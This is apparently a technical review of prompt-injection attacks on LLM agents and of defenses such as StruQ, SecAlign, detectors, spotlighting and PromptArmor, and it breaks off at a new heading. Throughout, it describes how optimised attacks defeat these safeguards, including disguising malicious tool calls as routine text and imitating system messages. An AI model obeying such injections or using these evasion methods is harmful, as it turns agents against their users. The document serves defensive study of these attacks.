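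A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its number of tokens, and the shortest one for each challenge won $200, so participants kept revising texts that already worked. Because of this, and because participants varied in skill, the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of how hard a challenge was.

Often only a tiny share of submissions succeeded. On one workspace task, 0.2% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. On one travel task, the reported share for GPT-5 is 0.0%, both with and without a defense. Nasr and colleagues write that participants beat every challenge. If that includes the travel task, the 0.0% must be a rounded figure, with fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeding.

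The success rates of 100% for people collectively and 69% for the search come from the 29 scenarios that both attacked. A scenario counted as a success for people if any participant succeeded. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The best of the three beat the search by about two scenarios, which is too few to show that even a skilled person is better than the search.

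The collective result of 100% is also hard to compare with the search's score because up to several hundred people attacked each scenario independently, while the search ran only once. The search's results vary a lot between runs, so restarts would probably have raised its score, as repeated runs did in Hofer and colleagues' tests on GPT-5. People also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, whereas the search had the same limit for every scenario.

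Other conditions favored the search. It could use 800 queries per scenario, while the best participant needed as few as 50. In some runs against a hidden test, the model writing the texts had full details of the defense, which participants never received. A fair contest would give both sides the same information and the same number of independent tries.

### Larger and newer models

Automated attacks succeed much less often against stronger models. Hofer and colleagues' best attack succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B but only 4.7% on GPT-5, the newest model they attacked directly. The wording they developed for GPT-5 still worked on new combinations of tasks in the three environments used to develop it, but it never worked in the travel environment, which they had not used during development.

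An attacker who can't query a strong model might instead develop a text on a small open model and hope it also works on the strong one. Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The texts worked in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

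GCG mostly produces strings of odd tokens, and readable text can transfer better to other models. Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4o. It then succeeded in 56% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it had never encountered, but in only 1% on GPT-5. The two teams used different benchmarks, so their Gemini figures aren't directly comparable, but both found that attacks developed against other models rarely worked on GPT-5.

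Successful attacks also differ in style between models. Against Qwen3-4B, text that claimed authority and ordered the model to drop its task often worked on the first try. GPT-5 usually did not follow such orders. The texts that worked on it made the malicious action look like normal document content or a step that the user's request required. A detector for commanding language may therefore mainly catch attacks that a strong model would have resisted anyway.

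GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, which defeats an attack that needs the agent to act immediately. Chen and colleagues saw the same behavior in Claude Haiku 4.5 and suggest that developers could train models to do this.

Even so, the 4.7% is not a good estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed against models like GPT-5. Other attacks on the same family of models have given very different figures:

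| Attack | Target | Benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (Hofer and colleagues) | GPT-5 | AgentDojo, 80 scenarios | 4.7% of attempts; 30% of scenarios in four runs |
| AutoInject (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5-nano | AgentDojo, 949 scenarios | 11.5% of scenarios |
| RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues) | GPT-5 | InjecAgent, 100 test cases | 72% of cases |
| Evolutionary search (Nasr and colleagues) | GPT-5 Mini | AgentDojo, 80 scenarios | 75% of scenarios |

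The figures vary partly because researchers counted successes differently. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeds, whereas Hofer and colleagues ran each finished text six times and averaged the results. The models also differ in size, and InjecAgent's two-tool setup makes attacks easier. Budgets differ too, since a TAP run tries at most 120 texts. Nobody has run all four attacks on one model with one budget, so the table can't show which is strongest. But given the two highest figures, the lowest one doesn't prove that the GPT-5 models resist injection.

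## Do structured queries and training against injections hold?

Several defenses mark where the trusted part of a model's input ends and train the model to ignore instructions after that point. In their developers' tests, these defenses stop nearly all handwritten injections. Attackers who optimize their injections have beaten the best-known defenses in most cases, though sometimes only with access that an outsider wouldn't have.

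### StruQ: reserved tokens and a filter

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model should receive its instructions and its data separately, as a structured query. They draw an analogy to early payphones, which carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. A caller with a toy whistle of the right pitch could make free calls until phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel.

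The model still processes a single sequence, so StruQ has to imitate separate channels for instructions and data. A front end, which is ordinary software, places reserved tokens before the instruction, before the data and where the response should start. Only a few exact strings turn into these tokens, and the front end deletes those strings from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can join the characters on either side into another. This prevents an attacker from inserting the reserved tokens through the data, though they can still write text that resembles them.

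The reserved tokens do little until the model learns what they mean. Chen and colleagues start with a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, and fine-tune it on a public set of instructions with answers. They leave half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they add an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also insert a fake answer and imitation markers before the added instruction, so that the first task looks finished. The correct output is always the answer to the original instruction.

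The legitimate and injected instructions used in training come from the same collection, so the model can't tell them apart by topic or tone and has to use their position. An earlier defense, from the BIPIA benchmark, was trained on handwritten malicious instructions instead. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt it, one simple attack succeeded in 5% of cases on BIPIA's test set and 54% on their own.

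The test of StruQ used 208 examples, each with an instruction to print the word "Hacked" added at the end of the data. On undefended versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, the strongest handwritten attack succeeded in 96% of cases. With StruQ, no handwritten attack succeeded in more than 2%. The defense barely lowered the judged quality of ordinary answers.

Chen and colleagues also reported that optimized attacks still worked against StruQ. The search method TAP succeeded in 9% of cases on the defended Llama and 36% on the defended Mistral, while the gradient attack GCG succeeded in 58% and 56%, respectively. Chen and colleagues described StruQ as a first step and did not claim that it was secure against such attacks.

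They had tried their own adaptive attack, which imitated the markers with small differences in spelling, spacing or capitals. None of the nine variants succeeded in more than 1% of cases. This attack tested StruQ's format, which turned out to be stronger than what the model had learned about instructions in data. The injections used in training had nothing to do with the user's request, whereas 68% of the texts that TAP produced against StruQ were closely related to it in meaning. In the calendar example, such a text might present the email to the stranger as a step in finding out who is coming.

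### SecAlign: learning which answer to avoid

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), the next defense from the same group, changed the training objective. Let x be an input that contains an injection, y₁ the answer to the user's instruction, and y₂ the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimizes −log p(y₁ | x), which makes y₁ more likely but doesn't refer to y₂. For an image classifier with ten labels, that would be enough, since raising one probability lowers the others. A language model can write an enormous number of texts, so y₁ can become more likely while y₂ loses little probability. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier trained defenses failed against optimized attacks.

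SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers commonly use to make models favor the answers people prefer. It minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start, the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the right answer by 5 and lowers that of the stranger's answer by 15. The number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Comparing each probability with the frozen model's also discourages the new model from drifting further than it needs to.

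The training data needs no human labeling because each injected instruction comes from another example, whose existing correct answer serves as y₂, the unwanted answer. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

SecAlign's developers tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GCG and two other optimized attacks, again with the goal of making the model print one word. The most successful attack worked in 1% of cases on the Mistral model and 8% on the Llama model. The rates were 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 89% and 97% with no defense.

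Some of this protection carried over to other goals. On a benchmark of about 9,100 examples, each with its own injected task, a handwritten attack at the end of the data succeeded 6.5% of the time, down from 64.0%. At the start of the data, it succeeded 11.0% of the time, down from 54.7%. Training had always placed the injection at the end, so the model may have partly learned to ignore the last sentences. Attacks on StruQ succeeded at most 2.1% of the time on this benchmark, but only because it often also failed to carry out the user's instruction.

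SecAlign's training improved the model's ability to rewrite sentences that happen to be orders, a task that a model ignoring every command in its data would do poorly. Chen and colleagues tested 50 such sentences. The SecAlign model treated 52% of them as text to rewrite, compared with 16% for the undefended model.

### ASTRA: an attack on the model's attention

GCG's failure against SecAlign could mean that very few texts beat SecAlign, or that GCG is bad at finding them. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, examined the second possibility by running GCG twice on 50 of the same test examples, once with the gradient choosing which token swaps to try and once with random swaps. Both versions started from the same 20 random tokens and had GCG's standard budget.

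The two versions did about equally well. One could finish far ahead in a single run, but the difference shrank toward zero as Pandya and colleagues averaged over more runs. The choice of starting tokens mattered more than the gradient. Hofer and colleagues got the same result on Qwen3-4B with no added defense, which suggests that the problem comes from GCG's objective rather than from anything StruQ or SecAlign does to the gradient.

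Pandya and colleagues therefore gave the search a different objective. The model would follow the injected instruction if it were the only text in the input, so their attack, ASTRA, looks for added tokens that make the model process the input almost as if the instruction were alone.

The attack works on attention. Before a model writes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and the weights determine how much each token contributes to that head's output. If aⱼ is the weight on token j and J is the set of positions that hold the attacker's instruction, the loss for one head is

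ℓ = 1 − Σ aⱼ, summed over j in J

Suppose the instruction takes up three tokens, and an attention head gives them weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The loss is 1 minus the sum of these weights, or 0.80. If the attacker swaps one of the added tokens and the weights rise to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the loss falls to 0.25.

A model can have more than a thousand heads, and most have little influence on whether it writes the attacker's target word. Pandya and colleagues compute how strongly the log-probability of that word responds to small changes in each head's weights. They average this sensitivity over ordinary inputs and weight each head's loss by the average. Suppose the head above has a sensitivity of 0.6, and a second head has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a constant loss of 0.90. The weighted total starts at 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66 and falls to 0.33 after the swap. The three-quarters of heads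 with the lowest sensitivity get a weight of zero. This weighting led to a lower final loss than treating all heads equally or using only the first or last layer.

ASTRA has two phases. In the first, it swaps tokens to reduce the attention loss and keeps the text that makes the target word most probable. In the second, it runs ordinary GCG from that text. With 30 added tokens, for example, the first phase ran for 350 steps and the second for 150, which matches the 500 steps used for GCG alone.

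Pandya and colleagues ran both attacks on the SecAlign models, using the original instruction to print one word. Each percentage in the table is out of 40 cases.

| Added tokens (before + after the instruction) | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: ASTRA | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0 + 20) | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 (5 + 20) | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
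| 30 (10 + 20) | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 (15 + 20) | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA had a higher success rate than GCG in every row, but each case counts for 2.5 percentage points and some of the gaps are only a few cases. On Llama, adding five tokens raised ASTRA's success rate from 20% to 57.5%. The new tokens went before the instruction, whereas the earlier ones had all come after it, so placement may have helped as much as length. Hofer and colleagues also found that their attack worked best with tokens on both sides of the instruction.

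With 20 added tokens, GCG succeeded in 32.5% of cases on Mistral, where SecAlign's developers had reported 1% for the best of their attacks. The gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of 40 examples. Pandya and colleagues recommend starting such searches from random tokens instead of a fixed string, and a difference in starting tokens may explain part of the gap.

StruQ was easier to break. With 20 added tokens, GCG alone succeeded in 28 of 40 cases on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama, and ASTRA then succeeded in 10 of the 12 remaining cases on Mistral and 8 of the 17 on Llama.

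These attackers had the model's weights and knew its whole input, including the user's question, which a stranger writing a calendar entry would have to guess. They also only had to make the model output one fixed word, while emailing the stranger requires a complete tool call with the right address. The attack needs so much memory that Pandya and colleagues had to drop 10 of their 50 examples, probably the longest ones. Even so, 20 to 35 added tokens is few for an attacker who can write an entire email or web page.

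### Attacking the model while it is still learning

Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) introduces Checkpoint-GCG, which attacks these checkpoints in order. The tester first runs GCG on an early checkpoint, which has learned little of the defense, until it finds text that works. The tester then uses that text to start the attack on the next checkpoint, and repeats this up to the finished model.

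Checkpoint-GCG succeeded in up to 100% of cases on StruQ models and up to 96% on SecAlign models. Ordinary GCG did much worse on the finished models, both with its usual 500 steps and with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used in total, so the extra computation can't explain the difference. RL-Hammer uses a similar idea, training an attacker against an easy model and a robust one together.

Outsiders rarely have a developer's checkpoints, so this is a method for audits rather than a realistic attack. But the final attack text works on the finished model without access to the checkpoints. Ordinary GCG had failed to find such texts, which left open whether they were extremely rare or didn't exist. Since they do exist, an attacker with less access could in principle find one another way.

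### Testing more than one injected instruction

The main tests of StruQ and SecAlign all used the same injected instruction, to print one word. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) object that resisting one instruction is weak evidence that a model will resist others. They tested the defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers had released on many combinations of user task and injected task. Their two benchmarks were a set of seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, and a set of multiple-choice questions.

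Their measure scores how well the model performs the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. For tasks with a single right answer, this equals the attack success rate per case. They also designed an adaptive version of GCG that adds imitation markers. The filter removes StruQ's and SecAlign's real markers, so they used the ordinary tokens whose representations in the model are most similar to those of the real markers.

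| Attack and benchmark | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, language tasks | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Handwritten, multiple choice | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GCG, language tasks | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| GCG, multiple choice | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GCG with imitation markers, language tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| GCG with imitation markers, multiple choice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

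According to Jia and colleagues, the developers' own GCG tests had shown attack success of 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign. The variety of tasks can't explain the whole increase, because Pandya and colleagues' GCG attack broke a StruQ version of Llama-3 in 23 of 40 cases with the original single-word target. How each team ran the search must also matter.

Imitation markers made little difference to the handwritten attack, which fits the StruQ developers' finding that such markers don't work by themselves. The markers helped a lot when GCG could also optimize the text around them, so a developer who tests each technique separately could miss a combination that works.

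Part of the 0.10 and 0.14 on multiple choice could be due to chance, because a model that ignores the injection and gets the user's question wrong may still pick the attacker's answer. GCG may also be more effective when the target is a short answer, because it can push the model toward that answer without getting it to work through the attacker's question. That might be why SecAlign did so much worse on multiple choice than on the language tasks. The GCG figures also come from only 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for multiple choice.

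Jia and colleagues also object to how the developers measured utility. The developers had used a judge model to compare each version's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the defended and undefended versions won about equally often. Models of different quality can both do well against a weak model, so Jia and colleagues compared the defended versions directly with the undefended Llama, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and to 0.34 with SecAlign.

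SecAlign's developers had measured a drop of only two to three points on the full question set, but they tested versions built from base models. Jia and colleagues used 200 questions from that set and a version built from a model that already followed instructions. The true size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the original comparison was not strict enough to rule out a large one.

### The instruction hierarchy

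OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the division between trusted and untrusted parts to several levels. The developer's system message has the highest priority, followed by the user's message and then tool results. OpenAI trained its models to follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict, and deployed the method in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In the calendar example, the stranger's request arrives in a tool result, so the model should give priority to the user's question.

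Outside testers disagree about how well this worked. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues put the data in a tool result and tried one handwritten attack that ordered the model to print a word. It succeeded in 1% of cases. Jia and colleagues used a stronger handwritten attack on a wider range of tasks and got scores of 0.68 and 0.75 on their two benchmarks.

The difference is large for two attacks without optimization, and it supports the objection to testing only one injected instruction. It might also reflect where the data appeared, because the hierarchy gives a tool result low priority but offers little protection if an application pastes untrusted text into the user's message. Neither team could run a gradient attack, because OpenAI hasn't released the weights.

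### Meta SecAlign and black-box attacks

SecAlign's developers built an improved version into an open model with 70 billion parameters. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes two changes to the training examples. The injected instruction now appears at random positions, so the model can't learn to expect it at the end. The original model also now writes the preferred and rejected answers, which previously came from a public dataset. It produces the preferred answer by responding to the user's instruction and the rejected one by responding to the injected instruction.

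The second change is meant to protect utility. If the preferred answers come from another source, training also teaches the model that source's style and mistakes. When the model writes both answers itself, it mainly learns which instruction to follow. The finished model takes no more computation to run than the original.

AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search later succeeded in 96% of scenarios. This result is more relevant to agents than those for ASTRA and Checkpoint-GCG because the attacker had to trigger real tool calls in a simulated workplace, rather than get the model to output a single word, and did so without gradients or checkpoints.

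Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ with reinforcement learning, keeping the original goal of making the model print one word. Their attacker could add text before the data, but StruQ had been trained and tested with injections after it. The attack succeeded in every case they tried. Here too, a one-word goal provides limited evidence about harmful actions, so there is less evidence about them for StruQ than for Meta SecAlign.

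Most of the successful attacks on these trained defenses imitated a system message in ordinary words. The filter can't remove this text because it has no reserved tokens. A model that had fully learned to rely on the markers would still ignore the imitation, since it appears in the part marked as data, so the models evidently also respond to wording that sounds authoritative.

These defenses may still be useful against an attacker who copies a known attack text without revising it. On Jia and colleagues' language tasks, SecAlign cut the success of a strong handwritten attack from 0.52 to 0.06. The StruQ paper estimates that TAP and GCG take more than 100 times as much computing time as handwritten attacks. The extra computing time matters less if one optimized text works against many users, as the fixed wrappers found by RL-Hammer can.

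SecAlign's objective also seems to improve on StruQ's. GCG succeeded less often against SecAlign than against StruQ in tests by Pandya and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues. The advantage was large in some settings, but stronger searches still succeeded against SecAlign.

### Training against attacks that keep changing

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of early adversarial training for image classifiers, which gave meaningful protection only when developers recomputed the attacks throughout training. StruQ and SecAlign train on injected examples that are all prepared in advance from simple recipes.

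SecAlign acknowledges this difference and attributes it to computing time. GCG takes more than half an hour per example, and SecAlign estimates that running it inside the training loop would take thousands of GPU hours even for its small dataset. It used simple attacks instead, in the hope that they would be good enough. The later results show that they weren't, although none of these studies trained the same model both ways to measure how much a changing attack would have helped.

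Such training could take less compute with attacker models that write readable text than with GCG. OpenAI has tried self-play, a form of this training in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. Even then, the defending model becomes robust only to the kinds of attack that the search covers, as Nasr and colleagues note for images.

SecAlign's developers say that it can't be fully secure and may fail against attacks they didn't test, such as injections spread over several turns of a conversation. They recommend combining it with other defenses, including detectors, reformatting of the input and limits enforced outside the model.

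## Do warning prompts, rewriting and detectors hold?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add a warning to the prompt, rewrite untrusted text, such as a calendar entry, before it reaches the agent, or use a detector to withhold it. These defenses are easy to add and can be used with closed models. Attackers who optimize against them have beaten them in most tests, although a few of the defenses have made attacks clearly harder.

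### Eight defenses and an attack fitted to each

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses, adapting the attack to each. In half of their 100 test cases from InjecAgent, the attacker tries to make the agent take one harmful action, such as making a payment. In the other half, the attacker tries to steal data, which takes two tool calls. The researchers tested two small agents: Vicuna-7B, a chat model prompted to act as an agent, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model trained to call tools.

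The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defense. In every case, the attacker added optimized tokens to a malicious instruction to make the agent start calling the attacker's tool. Some defenses also required a second objective.

| Defense | How it works | What the attack optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | A small classifier flags suspicious tool results | The tool call and a "harmless" verdict |
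| Model as detector | The agent's own model answers whether a tool result contains an injection | The tool call and the answer "no" |
| Perplexity filter | Software rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable | The tool call, using readable text |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords outside text before the agent reads it | The tool call and a rewording that leaves the attack intact |
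| Warning | The prompt tells the agent to ignore outside commands | The tool call |
| Delimiters | Quotation marks set off the tool result | The tool call |
| Sandwiching | The prompt repeats the user's request after the tool result | The tool call |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | The developer trains the model on attacks that it resisted | The tool call |

When the agent's own model served as the detector, the attack minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

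L = α · L_agent + (1 − α) · L_detector

L_agent is low when the agent is likely to start the attacker's tool call, L_detector is low when the detector is likely to pass the text, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and a token swap lowers L_agent from 3 to 1 but raises L_detector from 0.5 to 4. The weighted sum rises from 1.75 to 2.5, so the search rejects the swap even though it would have made the agent more likely to start the tool call. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against image detectors.

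The fine-tuned detector, an open model from the security company Protect AI, splits text into different tokens than the agents do, so the attack alternated between the two losses at each step. This detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but flagged only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. The agents' own models, used as detectors, had flagged 34% and 72% of the original attacks, but none of the adapted ones.

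The perplexity of a text is exp(−average log p), where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The perplexity filter caught none of the original attacks, because those were ordinary sentences. It caught 65% of the attacks made with GCG, which produces odd strings with high perplexity. Zhan and colleagues then switched to AutoDAN, a related method that builds its string from left to right and favors readable tokens, and the filter caught 1% of those attacks.

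The attack on paraphrasing had two stages. The attacker first found tokens that made the agent obey the instruction, then appended more tokens that made the paraphrasing model copy the earlier text unchanged. A model that rewrites untrusted text also has to read it, so an attacker can inject instructions into that model too.

With no defense and no optimized tokens, the attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most of the defenses lowered these rates, and adversarial fine-tuning reduced Vicuna's to 12%. The adapted attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against each of the eight defenses on Vicuna and each of the six tested on Llama. Zhan and colleagues did not test delimiters and sandwiching on Llama because its conversation format already separates tool results from the rest.

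These before-and-after figures reflect two changes, since the attacker both added optimized tokens and fitted them to the defense. For two defenses, Zhan and colleagues also tried tokens optimized against an undefended agent. Against the perplexity filter, these tokens succeeded in 24% of cases on Vicuna and 22% on Llama, while tokens fitted to the defense succeeded in 76% and 61%. Against paraphrasing, fitting raised the success rate from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama. So the fitting mattered a great deal, except perhaps for paraphrasing on Vicuna, which did little to stop even tokens that weren't fitted to it.

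The attacks could probably have been stronger, because they optimized only the agent's first tool call. Across the defenses, they succeeded in about 90% of the single-action cases but only 68% of the data thefts on Vicuna and 57% on Llama. On the other hand, few attackers have the weights of both the agent and its defense, and both agents were weak models by current standards. The study also didn't measure how much each defense interfered with ordinary use.

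### Spotlighting and sandwiching

Spotlighting is a more elaborate version of the delimiters that Zhan and colleagues tested. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to transform untrusted text so that its origin is more obvious to the model. Delimiting puts markers around the text, marking inserts a special symbol throughout it, and encoding converts it into a code the model can read. An added instruction tells the model to treat text in this form as data. The paper reports that spotlighting significantly reduces attack success.

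Inserting markers into text may protect a model for a different reason than the intended one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for Google's Gemini models that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Tests suggested that the markers helped mainly by splitting the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to respond to it but still able to summarize the email. If so, the protection depends on how a particular text breaks into tokens. According to the paper, the defense will probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. An attacker might also search for wording that still works with the markers inserted.

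Prompt sandwiching is meant to stop an injection from distracting the agent from the user's request. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) compared it with plain delimiters on a GPT-4.1 agent in AgentDojo, using the benchmark's four fixed attack texts and counting a success if any of them worked. The attack succeeded in 54.5% of cases with no defense, 51.5% with delimiters and 29.9% with sandwiching. Sandwiching also raised utility during attacks from 64% to 76%, so it has some value against texts that attackers reuse unchanged.

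In one successful attack, Nasr and colleagues presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such an attack, and may even give the agent another reason to carry out the step.

### Four classifiers under evolutionary search

Nasr and colleagues tested sandwiching, the delimiter form of Spotlighting, and four detectors. Three of the detectors, Protect AI's, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product.

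The evolutionary search received each detector's confidence score, its decision on whether to flag the text, and the agent's response. An outside attacker could normally get these scores only if the detector's weights were public, but attackers do not always need them. Yin and colleagues gave their attacker only the defended model's output, and report that none of the eight defenses they tested both resisted the attack and stayed useful on ordinary tasks.

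The table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's best-known fixed text, followed by the share of scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
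| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against every defense in the table except PIGuard. PIGuard was also the most resistant on Llama and Meta SecAlign. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed text never worked, even with no defense, so testing a new detector on this model with that text alone would reveal nothing about the detector. The figures for Protect AI cover fewer attacker goals because its detector wrongly flagged some of the attacker's target secrets as attacks and removed them. This difference in goals may be why its attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate with no defense.

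Nasr and colleagues conclude that Spotlighting and sandwiching do not make models more robust. This fits three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Each scenario was run only once and runs vary a lot, but a gap of about 22 scenarios out of 80 is hard to explain by luck alone. Successful searches also needed more queries, with a median of 73.5 instead of 58. GPT-5 Mini might be better at following the added instruction about the markers, though nobody has tested this. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and a defense that an attacker can beat in about half of scenarios is still weak. However, the result does show that changing the prompt can help some models against an adaptive attack.

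### Why ordinary business text gets through

Many of the texts that evaded the classifiers contained no threats and no order to ignore the user. One that got past Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as routine record-keeping that company policy requires after someone moves a meeting. Real offices produce many notes like that. Whether this one is malicious depends on whether the policy exists and what the user asked for, which a classifier can't determine from the tool result alone.

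Making the detector stricter doesn't solve this. Suppose it gives every calendar entry a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. If the stranger can write a working injection that scores the same as the median harmless entry, blocking it also blocks at least half of all harmless entries. The detector helps only to the extent that working injections need wording that is rare in ordinary entries. A stranger who can see the detector's scores can use them to search for injections that work without such wording.

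The classifiers in these tests already blocked much harmless text. Nasr and colleagues measured utility with no attack on AgentDojo's user tasks:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 57% | 73% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 76% | 39% | 68% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 75% | 54% | 79% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 42% | 29% | 34% |
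| PromptGuard | 72% | 77% | 58% | 68% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 61% | 51% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 54% | 31% | 38% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped 29% of the attacks that the search could otherwise carry out, but it cut utility from 74% to 39%, so the agent lost nearly half of the tasks it could do. PromptGuard reduced utility only a little but gave almost no protection. Nasr and colleagues compared the detectors without varying their thresholds. They doubt that the more resistant detectors would stay resistant if developers tuned them to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

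False alarms add up because an agent may read several tool results in one task. Shi and colleagues found that Protect AI's detector flagged 28.4% of harmless tool results. If such errors were independent, an agent that reads three harmless results per task would have at least one flagged in about 63% of its tasks (1 − (1 − 0.284)³). On GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded about as often against Spotlighting as against PIGuard, but utility was 76% with Spotlighting and 54% with PIGuard.

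### PromptArmor

A detector based on a large language model can consider more context. PromptArmor asks an ordinary model, called the guardrail, to check whether a tool result contains an injection and to quote any it finds. Because the quotation may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, software searches the tool result for the same words in the same order, allowing anything between them, and deletes the match. The agent then continues with the rest of the tool result. Shi and colleagues argue that the guardrail can recognize an injection that has no suspicious wording if it doesn't fit the user's task.

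When GPT-4.1 was both agent and guardrail, none of AgentDojo's four fixed injection texts ever succeeded. The guardrail missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless ones, and utility during attacks rose from 64% to 72%. GPT-4.1 could therefore detect injections that it would often have obeyed as an agent.

Weaker guardrails did much worse. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections, and still missed 16% after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of harmless results. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind. Model size may explain part of the difference from Zhan and colleagues' study, whose 7- and 8-billion-parameter detectors missed many attacks even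 before the attacks were adapted.

False alarms can outnumber real attacks even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one tool result in 1,000 contained an injection, the GPT-4.1 guardrail would flag about six harmless results for each real injection it found. Because PromptArmor deletes only the suspicious passage, a false alarm does less damage than it would with a detector that withholds the entire entry.

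Nasr and colleagues didn't include PromptArmor among the twelve defenses they tested, but Shi and colleagues ran their own adaptive test of it. They used AgentVigil, an automated method that rewrites attack templates and keeps those that succeed more often and on more tasks. The five best templates it found against the defended agent succeeded in 0.34% of cases.

PromptArmor did much better than the classifiers, but the search may have been too weak to find attacks that work. When Shi and colleagues tried the same five templates on the agent without PromptArmor, the templates succeeded in only 37.0% of cases, compared with 70.5% for templates that AgentVigil had developed against the undefended agent. The adaptive search had therefore produced poor attacks in general. AgentVigil relied on successful attacks for feedback, and these are very rare against a strong detector. Each template also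 had to work for many goals. A harder test would be a search that rewrites the text for one scenario and uses the guardrail's answers as feedback.

### Other adaptive tests by developers

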